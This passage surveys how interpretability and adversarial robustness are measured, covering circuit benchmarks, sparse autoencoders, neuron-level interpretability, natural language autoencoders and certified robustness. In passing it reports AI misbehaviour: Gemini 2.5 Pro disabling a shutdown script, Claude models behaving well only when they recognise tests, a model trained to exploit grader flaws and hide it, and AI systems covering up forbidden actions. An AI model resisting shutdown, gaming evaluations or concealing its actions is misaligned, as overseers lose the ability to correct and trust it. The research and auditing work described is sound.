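DAS came first throughout, as expected, because it is the only method that builds its features to fit the variable. Plain neurons had a higher average than SAE features in all eight rows, and also in the eight matching comparisons on Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters, though some of those gaps were a single point. The test covers variables that researchers had named in advance and SAEs that other groups had already trained, so it provides little evidence about how well SAEs reveal concepts that nobody was looking for.

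The carry variable was the hardest to find. Even DAS reached only 65% in Llama-3.1's best layer, and Mueller and colleagues described the Gemma-2 results as chance level. Either these models don't add by carrying, or they store the carry in a form the methods can't detect, and the score can't distinguish between the two. The score also covers only examples that the model gets right, because the benchmark drops the others.

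### Later entries, and a loophole

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its best combination had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the leading version of EAP-IG. A second team discarded connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples of the data. This generally gave a low CMD, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The first team's paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), says the combined method had both the highest CPR and the lowest CMD. In the organisers' table, however, the second team's entry has a lower CMD on two of the three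 pairings of model and task that the combined method covered. The organisers declared no clear winner because the best method depends on the metric.

Their tables also show how much the two metrics can differ. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2, the leading EAP-IG version has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 puts the curve at least 2.2 away from 1 on average. Presumably one set was chosen for helpful connections and the other for strong connections of either kind.

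Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a newer method, RelP, was the best attribution method on MIB. RelP replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear approximations while it computes gradients, and needs only one backward pass. They also used it to build circuits out of individual neurons in Llama-3.1. On a test of subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"), about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. Replacing those neurons left the rest of the network with almost none of the behaviour. The circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring a layer's output, where the neurons' signals are already mixed, instead of the neurons themselves.

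One team entered the competition for variables, and it added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama-3.1, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 75% to at least 83% for its continent. Accuracy did not improve for the carry. The version the team tested scored 53%, and its best layer again reached 65%.

These gains are hard to interpret. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if they put no limit on the function that connects the two. As long as different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough function can work out which input the network received, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and choose activations that lead to the desired output. Researchers would then credit the network with an algorithm that the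 function is running. In the paper's experiments, language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task.

This is the same kind of control as the randomisation test for saliency maps, and here too a network with nothing to explain can get a perfect score. Allowing only linear connecting functions, as ordinary DAS does, avoids the problem, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Arad and colleagues accept that the non-linear entries need further controls to rule out the possibility that the added functions learned the variables themselves. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a perfect match required a less complex function as training went on, so researchers could report how complex a function they needed along with the accuracy it achieved.

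### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check a faithfulness score against it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *InterpBench* by building 86 small models whose circuits they chose themselves. They started from simple programs, which an existing tool called Tracr can compile into networks. Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones because most of their parameters are zero, so the researchers trained new networks to imitate them.

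During training, the researchers assigned each step of the program to a component and repeatedly swapped activations between inputs. They penalised the network whenever a swap in an assigned component failed to change the output as the program required, and whenever a swap in an unassigned component changed the output at all. Without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit also contributed to the output. For the 16 main models, training continued until each network passed both tests every time on held-out inputs.

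When researchers know a model's true circuit, they can count how many of its connections a method finds. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, with subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, on circuits worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two methods. On InterpBench, ACDC was significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly.

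Mueller and colleagues included one model of this type in MIB, and the results cast some doubt on faithfulness scores. They measured the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. Exact activation patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random choice, although it had the best CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small.

InterpBench is limited because its models are tiny and each performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Its models also have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. A method that fails on them could still work on large models, although Gupta and colleagues argue that it won't and that the benchmark therefore still works as a worst case. Their training procedure left the models with unusually small gradients, which may handicap methods that depend on gradients. Basic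 attribution patching, for example, did poorly on InterpBench but scored close to the best methods on several of MIB's language models.

A full explanation must also describe what each component does, as well as identify the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to test descriptions written by AI agents. The paper describes this as the first benchmark of its kind.

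### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score can rank two circuits in the wrong order. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage. Their main faithfulness score, $F$, measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match those of the intact model on one set of prompts. To decide which circuit was really better, they used a second set of prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. (On one task they counted correct answers instead.) They call this share $Q$. The score misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ when

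$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times each on 14 tasks, ten of them from InterpBench. For the other four, including the Mary-and-John task, researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. On these four, when activations from other prompts were used as replacements, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP (a version of subnetwork probing that works on connections), 15.9% for attribution patching, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. A score unrelated to $Q$ would misrank about half of the pairs that weren't tied. Two other faithfulness scores, including one based on the difference between logits, did about as badly.

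The results depend heavily on the choice of replacement. With average activations, the rate for EAP-IG rose to 46.2%. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to known circuits and replaced signals from outside the circuits with zeros. On a task about comparing years, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

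Most mistakes with activations from other prompts were much smaller. For EAP-IG, the average loss from following the score was 1.1 points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 1.1 points is about three answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues counted pairs however small the gap between the two circuits, so some misranked pairs probably contain equally good circuits. Other misranked pairs contain circuits that clearly differ in quality. In the experiment with edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the four hand-studied tasks involved a loss of at least 5 points.

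Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive a mixture of signals from two different inputs, which never happens in normal use. A circuit may score well because it handles this mixture, not because it matches what the model normally does.

To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and scored both again. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per case and needed only one to work, which makes the figure of 96 less striking. The restored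 signals may also give a circuit information that it couldn't compute alone. Still, the experiment shows that the surrounding signals can decide which circuit scores higher.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their test of the better circuit, $Q$, could suffer from the same distortion, because it also replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The test also measures only behaviour, and a circuit can give the same answers as the model through different computations. The misranking rates therefore show how often two imperfect tests disagree, one of which is closer to what researchers care about.

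Faithfulness scores can still distinguish a serious method from random choice, where the gap in CMD is often 0.6 or more, but they are a poor basis for choosing between methods with similar scores. Geng and colleagues did not test MIB's summary scores, which average over many circuit sizes, but those scores use the same kind of replacement. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one method recovers a model's mechanism better than another. Circuits that people worked out by hand aren't a dependable substitute. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as the model only 34% of the time.

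### Testing more than faithfulness

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every method on five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether the importance that a method assigns to components matches the effect of intervening on them;
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the identified components account for;
- stability, or whether the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased input;
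- causal validity, or whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- human interpretability, or whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

Each dimension has suggested formulas. For causal validity, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 27% when researchers disable a circuit, and 72% when they disable everything else. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7 and its sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If disabling the circuit lowers the score by 63 points on the target task and by 7 points on each of three others, specificity is 63/84 = 0.75. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with those of randomly chosen components of the same size, because disabling any large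 part of a network does some damage.

MIB mostly covers causal validity. It doesn't measure whether a method finds the same circuit twice, or whether the result helps anyone. Scoring a method on all five dimensions would show if it does well on one measure and badly on the rest, but the problem that Geng and colleagues found would remain, because the sufficiency score also depends on replacing everything outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues concede that their formulas are not the only reasonable ones, that pass marks would be somewhat arbitrary, and that running every test, especially those with human participants, may take too many resources for large studies.

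Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply a more general standard. They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong; reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up across runs and under small changes; and predictive of how the model will behave in new situations. They rate four families of methods, and none meets all three criteria:

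| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models make their decisions through concepts that experts have defined, so an expert can correct a wrong concept and see whether the output improves. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not give reproducible results because the features they find depend on the data used to train them. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests was found with chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

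The ratings are judgements from a position paper, not experimental results, and they don't cover circuits as a separate family. Lee and colleagues criticise causal methods more broadly, because the same intervention can affect several behaviours or work on one input and fail on a similar one, and because several explanations can fit the same results. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el" might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Every intervention on sentences like those in the training text would support both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need a sentence that breaks the pattern, such as one about a male nurse.

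## Is interpretability progress a matter of understanding more or of being more useful?

An explanation of a model can pass every test of faithfulness and still cover very little of the model or be useless. Researchers therefore also judge progress by how much of a model they can explain, and by whether an interpretability method does a practical job, such as detecting harmful requests, better than something simpler. These two measures led to different conclusions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers had hoped would break any activation into readable parts.

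### How researchers train and score a sparse autoencoder

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

It has two parts. The encoder reads an activation vector $x$ and gives each of a large set of features a strength $f_i$, which is zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results to rebuild $x$. Leaving out constants, training minimises

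$$\Big\|x - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that a person has only a few features to read. Reducing one term can increase the other. Suppose an activation of length 1 lies exactly along one feature's direction, and the SAE gives that feature strength $f$. The loss is then $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.2 the best strength is 0.9, so some error remains even though the SAE has found the right feature.

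To score reconstruction, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, but 2.2 with the rebuilt activations and 6.0 with zeros in their place, the SAE recovers (6.0 − 2.2)/(6.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss. The sparsity score is the average number of active features. Researchers often use language models to check readability. One model describes what the passages that most activate a feature have in common, and another uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

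An SAE can do well on all of these and still have unhelpful features. For example, a model might represent "French" and "legal text" in two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 on a French contract. Two separate features add 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single "French contract" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2 and adds only about 1.41λ. The combined feature is sparser and just as accurate, and a language model could describe it well. But anyone who used the SAE's separate "French" feature to find French text would miss the contracts. SAEs that cap the number of active features instead of penalising their strength have the same weakness, because a combined feature counts as one active feature instead of two.

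### The practical tests

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) think in hindsight that they made significant tactical errors. They had reduced reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but nobody could say how low the error needed to be or what reducing it further would make possible. Larger SAEs also picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggests that this error wasn't just noise.

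Nanda and colleagues learned more from tasks with an outside measure of success. In one, they compared two kinds of probe for classifying activations. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation vector, whereas a sparse SAE probe uses a few features that a person can inspect. The team predicted that the sparse probe would cope better with data unlike its training data, presumably because it would rely on real concepts rather than accidents of the training set. This prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team mentions one counterexample, in which SAE features seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. The team cut back its SAE research because the results didn't justify the effort going into it across the field, though it didn't consider the technique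 useless.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives similar evidence, since plain neurons matched its variables better on average than SAE features did. But in tasks like these, researchers can train a detector on labelled examples, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage because they learn without labels. The better defence of SAEs, which Nanda and colleagues accept, is that they reveal things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in June 2026, and presented a new variant.

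### The case for pragmatism

By December 2025, the DeepMind team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. In the approach it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a real problem in making advanced AI safe, choose a proxy task on current models, and first try the methods that take the least effort. These methods can include reading a model's written reasoning or rewording the prompt.

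Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on the model, the rate fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model by subtracting from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method. Nanda and colleagues point out that the direction might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misaligned behaviour, but they doubt that this happened.

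In a case the team investigated itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

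This position is most persuasive if human-level AI may be only a few years away. Partial understanding has already helped with real audits, while near-complete reverse engineering still looks remote. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some legible structure, which explains the successes so far, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

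Practical tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and miss any serious deception. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep asking how the task could differ from the problem they care about.

### The case for full understanding

Critics doubt that anyone can choose the right tasks in advance. One of them, commenting on the DeepMind article, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that methods that study a model's internals take more resources, but researchers judge them against methods that take fewer and treat the model as a black box. As a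 result, the work that survives is whatever beat the black-box methods, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

General understanding might also reveal safety problems that no collection of detectors can. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to an early statement of the field's purpose, which included identifying unknown safety problems and perhaps even anticipating those of future models. A good detector for a known problem in a current model gives little assurance about either.

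The two camps are closer than this makes them sound. Nanda and colleagues want some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven science, though they say their own team disagrees about how much, and they find it hard to tell whether too many researchers are working on ambitious reverse engineering. They also accept understanding itself as a practical task, as long as an explanation leads to a prediction that could fail. The camps still disagree about how much time there is and how messy networks are. A complete account of a network made up mostly of special cases may be too long for anyone to use, but if networks are mostly orderly, the DeepMind team may have given up too early.

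### Are neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that neural networks are mostly orderly. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, revisits the evidence that convinced the field otherwise, including a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and an early image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes these findings to the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With later improvements to the architecture but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, researchers can study a network directly, without first using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to untangle it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

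The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came out in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. A neuron here is one hidden unit in the layers that alternate with attention, and it outputs a single number. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks.

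Researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what makes each neuron fire and what the rest of the network does with its output, and sorted these roles into groups. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy. When researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with values simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

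The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. A description that just said "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones without capturing any finer detail. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only a neuron's strong activations. The first result shows that few neurons matter at any moment, but a person could still find those few impossible to interpret.

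The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Holding the rise in loss at 2.9%, the test measured how many neurons each model needs per token. Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
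| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The number of neurons matters more than the share for anyone who hopes to explain a whole computation neuron by neuron. Goodfire's 7.8% also left out a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on the model Goodfire used.

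*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, reports more favourable results. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1 fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged only by its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, which makes them harder to edit, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

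Neurons also do reasonably well by the practical standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. These results are respectable for a method that needs no additional training, and they fit Arora and colleagues' finding that small sets of neurons can carry out a task almost alone.

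Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability products under the name Silico and advertises them on the same website as its research. That research includes *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which relies on trained probes. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make outside replication more valuable, though they don't make the measurements wrong. So far, outsiders have tested the sparsity claim more thoroughly than the claim that most neurons have one main job.

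### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into components and explain how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science at other levels of description.

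One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is a natural way to find out. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text looks tractable.

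### Turning activations into text

The leading example of such translation is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but it uses a few paragraphs of English in between. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and tries to reproduce $h$. Training minimises

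$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\|^2$$

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both modules on another Claude model's summaries of text. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer more the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it makes no error. It typically starts at 0.3 to 0.4 and ends at 0.6 to 0.8.

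A high score doesn't show that the English is true. The two modules could develop a private code in which words lose their ordinary meaning, and in some early runs without the preparatory stage, the text degenerated while the score went up. The verbalizer could also infer and describe something the activation doesn't contain. Since it was trained on summaries that a Claude model wrote by guessing what a language model would be attending to, its text would probably sound like an account of a model's thoughts even if it wasn't one.

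Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning. False statements were a bigger problem. Descriptions often mentioned names or quotations that weren't in the text the model had read. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so better reconstruction did not mean more truthful descriptions. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, as were statements that recurred over several tokens. These checks work only for statements about the text, because nobody can look up what a model believed.

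Interventions give some indirect evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than when they added a random vector. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile and does not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

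The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure it was being tested.

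The most practical test was an audit. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI responses, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help, although their defenders recommend them for this kind of open-ended search. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what the habits had in common. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents that taught the model about the flaws, but the SAE may have mainly helped them search those documents.

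The audit has its own weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an existing grading rubric to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is reasonable but probably favours NLAs. An NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the grading systems. And when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents, they did well without an NLA, and having one didn't help.

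*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and because the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede the first point, which is fair. The second doesn't establish that NLAs aren't useful, given the audit and a case in which they led Anthropic to faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, and the team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt, but not the answer, into English.

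The computation required limits what NLAs can do at present. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

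## How is robustness to deliberate attack measured?

Robustness to deliberate attack is defined more exactly than interpretability, at least for image classifiers, because researchers can specify how much an attacker may alter a picture. Systematic study dates from about 2013, when two groups independently found that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image, invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. A classifier can therefore label grainy photographs correctly and still mislabel almost every picture that someone has deliberately altered.

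### Robust accuracy and the threat model

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier $f$ robust at an image $x$ if it gives the same label to every image $x'$ within a distance ε of $x$. Robust accuracy is the probability that the classifier is both right and robust:

$$\text{Acc}(f, \varepsilon) = P\big(f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = f(x) \ \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\big)$$

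Here $y$ is the true label and $d$ measures distance. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows. The classifier that always answers "stop sign" would be counted as correct only on actual stop signs.

The choice of $d$ and ε is part of the threat model, a description of what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they have. Tocchetti and colleagues describe the usual options. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows much less. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label. Three measures of the size of a change are common: L0 counts how many numbers in the image differ, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single number.

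Two threat models dominate robustness research on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "ship". Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. The first threat model lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels (L∞ = 8/255). The second limits the L2 distance between the original and altered photographs to 0.5, with the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the second limit, while changing a single value by 127 levels satisfies the second limit but far exceeds the first. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the threat model is reported with it.

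### Attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower one

Nobody can test every permitted change, because with 8 levels up or down, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 settings. Some programs can give an exact answer, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the computing time can increase very rapidly as the network grows. Researchers therefore usually work with two bounds.

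In these tests, an attack is a program that searches for a permitted change to an image that makes the classifier err. If it finds one, the classifier isn't robust at that image, but a failed search doesn't prove robustness because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label. A method may fail to find a proof even when the classifier is robust, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

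Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right. An attack finds changes that make it misclassify 250 of these, leaving 650, and a certificate covers 500. The robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 65%. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proofs can raise the lower one. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares the two figures as a check, since an accuracy under attack below the certified accuracy would reveal a faulty certificate.

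The bounds can be very close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% provable accuracy, so its robustness is undetermined on about 40 of the 10,000 test images. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the classifiers at the top of the leaderboard are far more accurate but have no proof of robustness.

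A certificate guarantees that a small change to an image wouldn't alter the classifier's label, but the label may still be wrong. During testing, researchers know the true labels, so they can leave incorrect predictions out of the count. They can't do this for new images once the classifier is in use, because they don't have the true labels.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates for networks of any size. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with an L2 size below

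$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Within that radius an attacker could change a single colour value by 163 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each.

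With two labels, the formula comes from the least favourable classifier that fits the probabilities, which separates the labels with a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image that far towards the boundary makes the vote a tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

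In practice the probabilities have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a cautious estimate of $p_A$, which kept the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, this took 110 seconds per image, and they certified a sample of 500. The best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier that achieved 49% at a radius of 0.5 got 67% of unaltered images right, while the one that achieved 12% at 3.0 got 44% right.

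The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the radius that the method can certify. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 1.2 from 1,000 copies and 1.9 from 100,000, even if every copy gets the same label. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that a false certificate rate of even 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that the computation required has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. The certificates can also be very conservative. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a notable gap between certified robustness and robustness under attack.

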